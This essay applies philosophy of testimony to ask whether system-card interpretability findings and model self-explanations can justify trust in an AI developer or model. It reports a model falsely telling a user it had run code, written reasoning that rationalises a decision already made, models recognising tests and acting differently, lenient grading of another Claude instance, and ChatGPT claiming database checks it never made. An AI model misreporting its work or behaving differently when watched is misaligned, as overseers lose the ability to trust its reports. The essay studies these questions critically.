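# Can interpretability evidence create trust in an AI developer or model that is not already trusted?

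## What interpretability reports and model self-explanations ask people to believe

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between the text it receives and the text it produces. The companies that build large language models do much of this research on their own products, and publish some of it in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Few people outside the company can repeat the measurements. Models also explain themselves, by giving reasons for their answers or by writing out their reasoning before they answer, and users can rarely check these explanations either. Most people therefore have to trust the model's own account or the findings of a company that sells it.

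Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains a typical finding. In a coding session, the model rewrote the computer opponent of a browser game and came up with two candidate strategies. In its testing notes, it told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had not run either strategy, because the session was chat-only and it had no tool for executing code. Anthropic examined the model's internal state at those words, using a tool that turns such states into English. The output included the phrases "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic calls this pattern fabrication awareness, meaning that the model makes something up and internally registers that it did.

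The measurement consisted only of internal states from an early snapshot of the model and the sentences the tool generated from them, which is narrower than its name suggests. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for places where the internal readings differed from what the model wrote. Claude sorted the results into ten patterns, and people reviewed the groupings. Anthropic concluded that the patterns resemble those in earlier models and that none points to significant misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that conflict with what the model's makers intend.

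An outside reader can check little of this. A model without code tools cannot have run code, so the claim in the testing notes was false, provided that Anthropic describes the session correctly. A customer could also give the released model similar requests and count the invented test results. But outsiders have no access to the snapshot, its internal states or the version of the tool that Anthropic built for Claude. When Anthropic announced the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it released the code, but it released trained versions only for several open models, whose inner workings anyone can download. Outsiders can therefore check only the part of the finding that needed no interpretability, and have to take Anthropic's word for the model's awareness, which is the actual news. The practice continues in the November card for the next version, which again has a section on the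 model's internals, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Weights, activations, features and written reasoning

A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are numbers it computes afresh for each piece of text as it turns input into output. They form long lists that nobody can read directly. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers have matched to something meaningful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's tool, gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The answer was 491, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was reading the question,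 before it had called the calculation tool.

A chain of thought is text that the model writes before its final answer. The model generates it as it generates any other text, and although it looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, nothing guarantees that it is faithful, meaning that it correctly states what produced the output. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes current chains of thought as plausible-sounding explanations for an output already determined. One of Anthropic's ten patterns fits that description. In it, the model reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the internal readings suggest that it had already decided.

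People therefore face two kinds of report. An interpretability report is a published claim about what a model computes or represents internally, based on examining its weights or activations. A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer or what it is doing, and this includes its written reasoning. In the browser-game case, an interpretability report contradicts the model's self-explanation.

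### From the model to the reader

The model itself can introduce error. The snapshot that researchers examine may differ from the product that people use, as it did here. The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, Anthropic's tool detected signs that the model interpreted the situation as a test in 16% of cases, though the model never stated this in writing. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model trying to hide its intentions might fool the whole assessment, and ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its own written reasoning.

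Next comes the measuring tool, a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The second receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. Writing h for the original activation, ĥ for the rebuilt one and h̄ for the average activation, the score is

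FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E stands for the average over many activations and FVE for "fraction of variance explained". A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. No term in the formula rewards truth, or even readable English. The English comes from an earlier stage, in which both copies learn from summaries that another Claude model wrote.

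So the tool can be wrong, sometimes plainly so. Given a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, it falsely reported that the context contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". People can catch such mistakes by looking at the text, but they have nothing to check the tool's claims about what the model was "thinking" against.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a paper by outside researchers, tests whether the score is a good guide to the accuracy of the tool's statements. The researchers used the public code to train the tool on a small open model, once from sensible starting descriptions and once from deliberately false ones. The sensible start ended with a score of 0.70 and the false start with 0.68, although 99.3% of the statements from the false start were implausible, meaning false as descriptions of the text. Even after the sensible start, only 7.6% of statements held up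 by the end. These percentages may not carry over to larger models, because the researchers used a small model and a fifth of the usual data. They note that Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 does much better, with 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details holding up. But the score is probably a poor guide to accuracy in larger models too, since the Opus 4.6 tool had a lower score, 0.61, despite its more accurate statements.

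The same experiments bear on whether a developer could build deceit into the tool. More or less as a joke, the outsiders added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every starting description. Training removed it within 100 rounds, because a fixed sentence uses up limited space and carries no information about the activation. A slogan therefore seems hard to plant, but a general habit of false description survived training.

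The browser-game reading looks fairly credible by this standard. Its phrases repeat one theme at several points in the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that thematic and recurring claims are more often true than isolated details. But they could establish this only for claims about the text the model was given, so applying it to claims about the model's inner reasoning is an extrapolation.

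Researchers then have to decide what the readings mean. In the arithmetic example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had rigged the calculation tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The readings contained references to deception at the word where the answer appeared, but not before it. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A second technique, which estimates which features caused an output, confirmed that the model had relied on an answer it had worked out in advance. A less careful researcher could have reported the same readings as evidence of planned deception.

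Using the word "awareness" in the browser-game case is a choice of the same sort. The activations may only have reflected the passage's resemblance to invented test summaries, which are common in text. That would be a weaker claim than that the model was aware of inventing this one. Researchers cannot observe the underlying belief, if there is one, but they can change the circumstances and see whether the readings shift as they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's suspicion that it is under test, and the readings moved in the predicted direction, for example falling when they made the test prompts more realistic. For the invented test run, Anthropic reports human review but no second method. It also matters who does the first reading. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades misbehavior slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that another instance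 of Claude produced it. That difference is tiny, but it is a reason to keep people in the process. A researcher who wanted to mislead would not have to falsify anything. Where several interpretations fit the readings, they could pick the comfortable one, and the published sentence would look the same as an honest researcher's.

The developer also decides what to publish. Anthropic illustrates two of the ten patterns and gives no count of how often each occurred. Published reports can also contain plain mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, included a quotation that came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company removed the quotation the next day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, had the wrong model's name on several figures for two days. These mistakes suggest ordinary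 haste, but a developer with something to hide could omit an awkward finding or print it where few will look. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, found worsened safety results beneath a reassuring headline in the June card.

Finally, readers can misunderstand the evidence without anyone misleading them. Anthropic reads the tool's sentences for themes and looks for corroboration before fully trusting them. But it subtitled its announcement of the tool "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and a reader could naturally take the sentences for a transcript of thoughts. A reader may also assume that what researchers found in an early snapshot applies to the released product. Most people will never open a card of more than 200 pages. They will hear about the finding from a journalist, a competitor or an enthusiast, any of whom could leave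 out the qualifications on purpose.

A model's self-explanation reaches the user directly, without a researcher or measuring tool in between, but the developer has still shaped it through training. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5.1, the model's most frequently expressed concern was that its self-reports might not be valid, since it might be answering positively only because it was trained to. Experiments can test some self-explanations against what actually drives a model's answers, but an ordinary user sees only the explanation.

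### Testimony, reliance and trust

The reader receives what philosophers call testimony, a statement offered to others as true, which they believe, if they do, on the word of its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the central puzzle as how people learn from a speaker's say-so, given that so much of what they know about history, science and one another reaches them that way. A measuring tool's output is not testimony, just as a thermometer reading is not, but Anthropic's published statement that the tool produced this output and that it has a particular meaning is.

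Self-explanations are harder to classify as testimony. Marchal and colleagues cite scholars who deny that AI systems have communicative intentions in the way that humans do. If those scholars are right, a model's statement that "in my runs v2 wins decisively" may not be testimony in the full sense. The user who reads it is still in much the same position as someone listening to a person, because the statement is presented as true and is hard to check.

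Relying on a source means acting as if it will be right, while trusting it also means counting on its honesty and good will. An investor may rely on a company's accounts without trusting its directors, because false accounts would land them in court. Marchal and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher John Hardwig, say that a trustworthy source must not only speak truthfully but also recognize the limits of its own expertise. A research team that sincerely overrates its measuring tool would fail the second requirement.

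Evidence can also affect belief in a claim, trust in the model and trust in its developer differently. Suppose that an independent laboratory obtained the snapshot from the browser-game case, examined it with a different tool and found the same thing. People should then be more confident that the model internally registered that it was inventing tests. They should not trust the model more, because the laboratory confirmed that it told a user about tests that never took place. Their trust in Anthropic need not change much either, because one accurate claim doesn't show how the company chose it or what else it found. By contrast, a reader who already trusts Anthropic will accept its statement that Mythos 5.1 goes along with instructions to assert falsehoods more readily than recent Claude models do, and will trust the model less as a result.

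The question is whether someone who has no justified trust in a developer or model can gain it from interpretability reports or self-explanations. That person may have no opinion of the source or may have definite reasons to suspect it. Trust is "justified" when the person has good reason for it. Measuring how trusting people feel would not answer the question, because an attractive diagram can make people confident for no good reason, and a stubborn skeptic can refuse trust that the evidence supports.

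There are four main views on what justifies believing what one is told. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionism requires a hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable that do not ultimately rest on other testimony. Non-reductionism lets a hearer believe a speaker unless there is a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the belief's justification. On the assurance view, testimony justifies belief because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. The fourth view holds that people who can inspect the evidence do not need to trust whoever supplied it.

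## The view that reasons to trust the source must come first

Suppose someone with no opinion of Anthropic reads in its system card that a model internally registered that it was fabricating something. A reductionist would say that this reader is not justified in believing the claim until they have some reason, other than the company's own assurances, to think the company is reliable on the matter.

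David Hume gives the classic argument in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argues that nothing about testimony itself guarantees its truth. People believe witnesses because they have found that what witnesses say usually matches the facts, and they should believe them only as far as that experience supports. Experience also teaches people when to be careful, for instance when a witness stands to gain from being believed.

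In the chapter "Of Miracles", Hume turns this into a test for surprising reports. If a man claims to have seen a dead person come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more likely that this happened or that the man is lying or mistaken. He accepts the report only if "the falsehood of his testimony would be more miraculous" than the event. He thought no report of a miracle had ever passed this test.

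System cards do not report miracles, so their claims need less support. Most people who use chatbots have seen them make things up, and will readily believe a report that a model invented a test run. Anthropic's conclusion that none of its ten patterns points to significant misalignment is harder to accept on the company's word. It would not be very surprising if that conclusion were false, because the measuring tool makes mistakes, the model sometimes recognizes tests, and the company chooses what to publish. The conclusion may well be true, but a reader who has only the card can't say that it would be more surprising for it to be false than true.

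### Reasons to believe this speaker, on this occasion

In the modern version of the view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a hearer is justified in believing testimony if and only if they have positive reasons that do not rest on testimony and have no undefeated defeater, meaning no remaining reason to think the testimony false or probably false.

Both reductionists and non-reductionists require an absence of defeaters, but reductionists also demand positive reasons because they worry about gullibility. Without that demand, a person could justifiably believe an unknown blogger on a random website just because they had heard nothing against the blogger.

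Global reductionists think that the positive reasons must show testimony in general to be reliable. Nobody could show this alone, since a person can confirm only a small fraction of what they have heard about history or medicine. General reliability would also reveal little about a particular kind of testimony. Friends may be reliable about their taste in music but not about politics, and a reader who established that people mostly tell the truth would have learned almost nothing about whether system cards are reliable.

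Local reductionists ask only for reasons to believe this speaker on this occasion. The standard defense is by Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*. She agrees that the global project is hopeless and considers it beside the point. On her definition, a speaker S who asserts that P is trustworthy with respect to that utterance if and only if

- the utterance is sincere; and
- S is competent about P on that occasion, meaning that if S were sincerely to assert that P, P would be true.

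The two parts correspond to Hume's two worries, that a witness may be lying or mistaken. The definition is deliberately narrow, so someone who is notoriously inaccurate can still be trustworthy about what they had for breakfast, and a developer could be trustworthy about what its model wrote but not about what the model was "aware" of.

On Fricker's view, people may take a speaker to be sincere without vetting them first, as long as they stay alert for signs of unreliability and notice none. They may also assume the speaker is competent on subjects that people nearly always get right, such as their own name or what is in front of them. On other subjects, they need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. People are rightly slower to believe without checking when a mistake would have serious consequences.

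These allowances do little to support trust in a developer's report. Fricker thinks that hearers can often detect insincerity because most people are not expert liars and their manner gives them away. Readers of a report that many employees drafted and edited have no such manner to observe. What a model represents internally is also far from an everyday subject like what someone had for breakfast.

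### What counts as an independent reason

For Fricker, reasons for believing a speaker are independent if they do not rely on that speaker's testimony. The encyclopedia's condition is stricter, since it requires that the reasons not ultimately rest on anyone's testimony. Almost no reader can examine a large model personally. Under the encyclopedia's condition, an auditor's findings would therefore be useless to anyone who knew of the auditor only by reputation, but Fricker's condition lets that person count them as evidence.

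Some independent reasons to trust a source concern its competence. Outside researchers retrained Anthropic's tool on a small model and learned about the method without taking Anthropic's word for it, although much of what they learned was discouraging. If a laboratory repeated a finding with a different tool, that would be a better reason and would bear directly on the finding.

A good track record can also help establish trust. If customers count how often a released model invents test results, and their figures match what the developer published, they have some reason to trust the developer. But a developer usually knows which of its claims customers can check, and it could be less careful about the rest. Its accuracy on the claims they can check is therefore weaker evidence about its other claims than it seems.

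Fricker ranks a speaker's track record below an understanding of why the speaker is saying what they say. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food from the farmer every morning until the morning he kills it. The chicken relies on the farmer's record without understanding his motives. A reader of a system card can similarly ask whether the company would face a lawsuit if a statement were false, whether employees could expose it, and whether the finding embarrasses the company or helps it sell something. Public knowledge of the law and the market is enough to answer much of this. An embarrassing finding is some evidence of candor, though a company might also publish a small embarrassment to make a larger reassurance more believable.

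A developer's description of its own safeguards against error is not independent support for its claims. Anthropic reports in its card that people reviewed Claude's groupings of the ten patterns. That is a sensible precaution if they did it well, but outsiders know of the review only from the card.

### The gauge that checks itself

The best-known illustration of the reductionist's complaint comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, although he thought that people naturally and rightly give some credit to what others tell them. He wrote that trying to prove by reasoning that human reason is reliable is as absurd as trying to settle whether a man is honest by asking him, since a liar would also say yes.

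*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) gave the problem its name. An argument is epistemically circular if anyone who relies on its premises is already taking its conclusion for granted. This differs from a logically circular argument, which has its conclusion among its premises. Alston's example is an argument that sense perception is reliable because most perceptual beliefs have turned out to be true. To check whether you really saw a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I have to look out of the window or at a photograph, and in both cases I am already relying on sense perception.

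A case from Jonathan Vogel makes the trouble easier to see. In the version in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013), Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has no reason to think so. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. She proceeds as follows.

1. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full.
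2. She combines what she saw with what she now believes. The gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, so the gauge was right.
3. She does the same every day for ten days, whatever the reading.
4. She counts ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Ten correct readings would be very strong evidence that the gauge works if Roxanne had really observed them. A gauge that picked at random among five possible readings would have about one chance in ten million of getting all ten right. But Roxanne would have given a broken gauge the same perfect score, because she checked each reading against a belief she got from that same reading.

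Vogel called this bootstrapping and used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a source that is in fact reliable. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem is much more general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that it affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable. Cohen's principle is that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. The encyclopedia adds that they must know this beforehand, since otherwise they could use Roxanne's method to gain both pieces of knowledge at once.

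Barnett argues that it is very difficult to reject only the last step of Roxanne's reasoning. If she is justified on the first day in believing that the tank is full, she can hardly doubt that a gauge reading "full" is correct. If she may believe this every day, she can hardly doubt that the gauge has made no errors in ten days, and a gauge with that record is almost certainly reliable. Philosophers have challenged each of these steps, but their challenges leave Roxanne believing something while refusing to believe what plainly follows from it. Barnett concludes that she was never justified in believing the first reading. An untested source may shift a hearer's confidence somewhat, but not enough to justify belief. This seems to me the best argument for reductionism, because it applies to everything an untested source says, including statements unrelated to its own reliability.

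The problem with the gauge also arises when a model says it is honest. A user asks a chatbot whether its explanations correctly state how it reached its answers, and it replies that they do. Barnett describes a similar case, in which Raymond visits an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks an islander whether he is a knight. A knight and a knave would both say yes, so Raymond cannot tell from that answer which of them he has met. The chatbot's user is in the same position, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves, and a model could have learned to call itself honest whatever goes on inside it.

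Asking more questions doesn't help if the user treats the answers as Roxanne treats her readings. Suppose a user asks a model for the reasons behind a hundred of its answers, accepts every explanation, and records each one as accurate. The model now has a perfect record, but the user has learned nothing about its honesty. People can do the same with developers if they read several system cards, believe each one, and come away with the impression that the company has always been right.

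A source's word can count against its own reliability even when it can't count in favor of it. For example, Mythos 5.1 told Anthropic's interviewers it was concerned that its self-reports might not be valid. If the concern is justified, people should be wary of those reports, and if it isn't, they should still be wary because the model has misjudged itself.

Roxanne needs an independent way to check her fuel gauge, such as a dipstick. Anthropic's researchers can check their measuring tool's claims about a text against the text itself, but they have no such check for its claims about the model's thinking.

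### Children, strangers and checkers

Critics say that reductionism would leave people with far too little knowledge. A three-year-old is too young to have gathered evidence that her parents are reliable, yet she surely learns from what they tell her. Fricker later exempted young children from the requirement to have such evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Against Gullibility* she suggests that the objection may really be to the idea that knowledge requires justification at all. Whichever reply is better, the example of children does little to show that adults should trust a company without prior reasons. Children have to believe adults in order to grow up, but an adult can suspend judgment about a model's activations without disrupting their life.

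Adults believe strangers too. When a traveler in an unfamiliar country asks a passer-by for directions to a hotel, believing the answer seems reasonable, although the traveler knows nothing about the passer-by. The reductionist can reply that the traveler knows quite a lot about the situation. People tend to know the streets around them and seldom gain anything by misdirecting a tourist, and the traveler will soon find out whether the directions were right. In contrast, a company reporting on its model's internals has much to gain from being believed, the subject is one where experts make mistakes, and readers have no similar way to find out whether the report was right.

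A more serious problem for Fricker is evidence from social psychology that people are bad at detecting false testimony. Other researchers dispute this evidence, but if it is right, staying alert protects hearers less than she supposes. People would also probably be bad at recognizing a dishonest system card by its tone.

The regress of checkers is the objection that remains mostly convincing. To confirm what Alice says, I may need Bill, and to confirm that Bill is reliable, I may need Carly. In ordinary life, the regress soon ends because someone checks directly. If a friend says he has a new puppy, I can visit and see it. Hardly anyone can check a model's activations this way, so for most readers, a laboratory that confirms a developer's finding is one more source they need a reason to believe.

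Taken strictly, the demand for prior reasons threatens even perception, and if those reasons must always come from another source, nobody can know anything. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, begins from the difficulty that people seem unable to trust their senses without first having reason to think them reliable, but could hardly get such a reason without using their senses.

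Alston's work suggests how a reductionist can demand independent evidence about developers without demanding it about eyesight. He calls a source basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that same source. Perception is plausibly basic, but a fuel gauge or a company is not. Fricker would add that readers can judge the laboratory by what they already know about universities, courts and commercial rivals, even though they learned much of it from other people, as long as they did not learn it from the laboratory itself.

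This answers the philosophical regress better than the practical one. When a developer keeps its model's weights private, it may be the only source of evidence about the model's activations, and outsiders are then almost as stuck as someone trying to check perception without perceiving. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody can learn the way to a hotel by asking, but it is much less absurd to conclude that the public does not yet know what happens inside a private model. The developer could address this by giving outsiders access to the model.

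### How trust can begin

Someone can still come to trust a source that they did not trust before. If Roxanne compares the gauge with a dipstick for ten days and they agree, she can leave the dipstick at home on the eleventh and believe the gauge's readings without checking them. Similarly, if outside researchers repeated a random sample of a developer's findings and got the same results, readers could be justified in believing similar findings that nobody had repeated. The sample would have to be random, or at least not chosen by the developer, for the same reason that a record of easily checked claims is weak evidence about the rest.

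Readers need independent reasons before they are justified in believing a report, but those reasons can arrive after the report is published. A reader might suspend judgment about a system card in June and be justified in believing it in December, after an outside laboratory has published supporting results.

How much the reader may then believe depends on what the laboratory tested. Successful checks of the readings about invented test runs would support similar readings, but would lend much less support to the broad conclusion that the model is not significantly misaligned. They would also be stronger evidence of Anthropic's competence than of its sincerity, since a company can measure accurately and still leave out results it dislikes. The reader could reasonably start relying on Anthropic's measurements before trusting Anthropic, and would have more reason than before to doubt the model's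 testing notes.

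## The view that a report may be believed unless there is reason for doubt

A non-reductionist would say that reader could reasonably believe the claim in June. On this view, someone who understands a claim and has no reason to doubt it is justified in believing it, so the outside laboratory's results in December would only strengthen a belief that was already reasonable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if the hearer has no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered reason for doubt. Reductionists share this condition but also require positive reasons for believing the speaker. Some non-reductionists add that the hearer must watch for defeaters.

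Much then depends on what counts as a defeater. Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false, from undercutting ones, which lower confidence in it, for example because the speaker often lies. A defeater can also be a doubt that the hearer ought to have but doesn't, so a reader can't keep the right to believe a system card just by not thinking about who wrote it. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If Sam is a notorious joker, you have reason to doubt what he tells you, but you may believe him if you learn that an extremely reliable polygraph registered his statement as truthful.

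### Why believe anyone by default

Thomas Reid defended the view in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), part of which appears in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He thought that people are naturally disposed both to speak the truth and to believe what others say, and that these dispositions fit together. He wrote even of the greatest liars that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". He thought people tell the truth spontaneously but need a motive to lie. He compared telling the truth to eating, and lying to taking medicine, which nobody does for its own sake.

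Reid used children as evidence that the tendency to believe others is inborn. If people learned it from experience, small children would believe the least and experienced adults the most, but the reverse is true. He also thought that people who waited for proof would believe almost nothing, since most could not find reasons for a thousandth of what they hear. Even understanding a sentence takes some faith in others, because a hearer expects people to keep using words in their usual senses. Nobody has promised to do so, and such a promise would help only someone who already took its words in their usual senses.

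C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) is the best-known modern defense of this view. Coady argues that it is hard to check whether testimony in general is reliable without relying on it, because we would have to compare what people say with the facts, and we learned most of those facts from other people. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, quotes Coady's observation that "Jones told me" can be as good an answer to "How do you know?" as "I saw it". Diller goes further and argues that even describing what we see requires a language, which nobody learns without picking up beliefs from others.

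This is a good argument against someone who proposes to doubt everybody at once, but it gives much less reason to believe a particular company. A person who doubts Anthropic's report can investigate it without circularity while still believing courts, textbooks and rival laboratories.

Tyler Burge made a more ambitious argument in 1993. According to his Acceptance Principle, people are entitled to accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reasons not to. An entitlement is a warrant that a person can have without being able to understand or state it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Tyler Burge*). *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) sets out Burge's reasoning in steps.

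1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because making meaningful claims takes a whole system of beliefs, intentions and reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings reliably form true beliefs and do not make assertions on matters beyond their competence.
3. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth, unless something tells against it.

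An obvious objection is that lying can be perfectly rational. Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests, so even a rational lie puts one function of reason in conflict with another. On his view, hearers may presume that a speaker isn't lying unless they have a particular reason to suspect it.

Graham accepts the principle but doubts this argument for it. Having a function does not guarantee success. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, and hardly any do. More importantly, reason could have the function of giving me true beliefs without also having the function of passing them on to you. Asserting something is an action, and people choose their actions for practical reasons. That seems right, and it is especially clear when a company publishes a finding, because publishing is a business decision.

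### Whether the presumption covers a developer's report

This view initially supports believing an interpretability report, because people wrote it in a language its readers understand and presented it as true. That support has two limits, though, even before we consider any reasons for doubt.

A reader needs a report to be accurate as well as sincere. Graham compares testimony to memory, which gives back true beliefs only if true beliefs went in. Anthropic's researchers may report exactly what they believe, but their report will be no more accurate than their measuring tool. The presumption in favor of belief also applies only to what the speaker actually claimed. Anthropic's own cautions about the tool do not support reading its output as a transcript of Claude's thoughts.

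A company that sells a model has a financial interest in people believing good things about it, but nearly every speaker wants to be believed. Malagutti reports an argument by Paul Faulkner that treats conversation as a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best for itself by not cooperating. The hearer wants the truth, while the speaker wants to be believed whether or not they are telling it. If wanting to be believed were enough to defeat the presumption in favor of believing a report, it would defeat the presumption for everybody.

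So an interest in being believed has to be more specific to count as a reason for doubt. A job applicant wants the interviewer to believe both the name on the application and the stated reason for leaving the last job. The interviewer has reason to doubt only the stated reason, because a falsehood there might help the applicant and would be hard to catch. The same is true of Anthropic's conclusion that none of its ten patterns points to significant misalignment. It would reassure customers even if it were false, and few outsiders could show that it was. A reader should treat this as an undercutting defeater, which means that the company's word is no longer enough to establish the conclusion, though the conclusion isn't thereby shown to be false or even improbable.

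Anthropic gains little by making up the finding that the model invented a test run, so that finding is easier to believe. But the company does gain if people think its tool can catch a model doing this. Its interest is therefore more of a reason to doubt that the model internally registered the invention than to doubt that it invented something.

Reid would not have objected to this. He thought that adults are right to learn to suspect some testimony, and that testimony has little authority on its own compared with what it gains when many disinterested witnesses who could not have colluded agree. A company describing its own product is a single witness with a stake in the outcome.

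Selective publication can weaken the inference from the published examples to an overall picture, even when every published finding is true. A reader could believe both of the patterns that Anthropic chose to illustrate and still not know how common the behavior is. Selection alone is again not enough reason for doubt, since every writer leaves things out. The reader also needs some reason to think that the choices favor the company. The outside review provides one, since it found worsened safety results beneath a reassuring headline in the June card.

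### Whether it covers a model's explanation of itself

Reid thought the disposition to speak the truth was part of human nature, but a language model's dispositions come from training. It first learns to continue text that people wrote, and then to give the kind of answers people approve. Since people mostly write what they believe, the first stage may pass on some of their truthfulness, but they weren't writing about why this model gives the answers it does. The second stage rewards approved explanations, and the people approving them usually can't tell whether an explanation matches the model's computation. Reid thought that people lie only when something tempts them to, whereas every time a model explains itself, its training pushes it toward the kind of explanation graders liked.

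Burge's argument looks more promising, because he meant it for rational sources of any kind. Graham remarks that the source could be a Martian or "an intelligent blob". The argument therefore covers a fluent chatbot only if the chatbot is a rational source. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), argues that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense and so can't be sincere, since sincerity requires a distinction between what one believes and what one says. Magnus also holds that chatbots have a model of discourse but none of the world, which is hard to reconcile with newer evidence. In the arithmetic example, Claude Opus 4.6 kept its own correct answer when its tool gave a false one. And if Anthropic's reading of the browser-game session is right, the model registered one thing and wrote another. That would be some evidence that it has the distinction sincerity requires, though it would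 also suggest that the model was insincere in that session.

Even a reasoning model might not have the function that Burge needs. For Graham, a thing's function can come from the effect that explains why it is there. Applied to training, this suggests that the function of a model's self-explanation is to win approval, which a false explanation can also do. Burge could resist the comparison, because he denies that the functions of reason reduce to biological ones. But he would still need grounds for thinking that training had produced a reasoner committed to telling others the truth. Fluent English is weak evidence of that when a company built the system to produce it.

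In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) thinks that people are too quick to withdraw this presumption from chatbots. Users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and rely on what they say about history or law, so they treat them as informants rather than as instruments like thermometers. Yet many dismiss out of hand anything a chatbot says about its inner states. Petruzella is mainly concerned with reports of feelings and experience, and asks only that people evaluate these reports as they would other testimony, whatever credence they end up giving them.

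That is reasonable, but a reader can meet the demand and still have doubts. Petruzella also describes a "credibility trap", in which training a model to deny that it is conscious makes its denials suspect, and training it to claim consciousness or to sound unsure would make those statements suspect too. The same applies to a model's explanations of why it gave an answer. This is an ordinary undercutting defeater, because it concerns how the statement was produced. Someone who doubts a self-explanation for this reason would have similar doubts about an employee reading from an approved script, so the doubt isn't prejudice against machines.

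Models have also reported checks they never made. Magnus recounts a 2023 case in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had supplied were real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. The decisions did not exist, and two lawyers were fined for citing them. A far more capable model did much the same when it invented the test run in the browser game.

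People still believe one another despite a few known lies, so these cases alone don't justify doubting every explanation a model gives of itself. They do justify doubting similar statements, where a model says that it checked or ran something but shows no result. A log of the model's actions could restore the user's confidence, as the polygraph did for Sam. An interpretability tool might do the same for claims about the model's reasoning if it were as reliable as that polygraph and the user did not have to take the seller's word for what it showed.

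### The aliens' notebook and the hybrid view

Critics think the presumption is too generous even when nobody has found a reason for doubt. Fricker's example of the anonymous blogger supports this objection, but Jennifer Lackey's example is harder to answer. You see some aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be in English, and according to it, hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence that this is false or that the aliens are dishonest, because you know nothing about them. Lackey concludes that it would be irrational to believe the notebook, and therefore that a lack of reasons for doubt is not enough to justify belief.

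Many non-reductionists base the presumption on facts about human social life, so they can reply that it doesn't cover aliens. Malagutti objects that the hearer is then relying on background information about speakers, as reductionists say hearers must, and prefers Burge's version because it rests on the nature of reason. The drawback seems to be that its defenders must say that believing the notebook could be reasonable. Non-reductionists could also reply that an adult who knows nothing about a source ought to have doubts about it, so that ignorance is itself a defeater. That answers the alien case, but it concedes most of what the reductionist argues.

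Lackey proposes a hybrid view, which she sums up as "It takes two to tango". The hearer needs enough positive reasons that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. For much of a system card, the hearer's requirement is fairly easy to meet. Anyone who knows that companies face lawsuits and that employees talk has some reason to accept that the browser-game session took place.

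The speaker's part is harder, and readers can't see whether the company has done it. Suppose two people with the same background knowledge read equally careful cards from two developers, only one of which measures reliably. Only that developer's reader would be justified in believing the card. Most of the details that Anthropic's tool reported for Claude Opus 4.6 did not hold up, and a company that passed such details on as facts would fail Lackey's condition even if it was honest.

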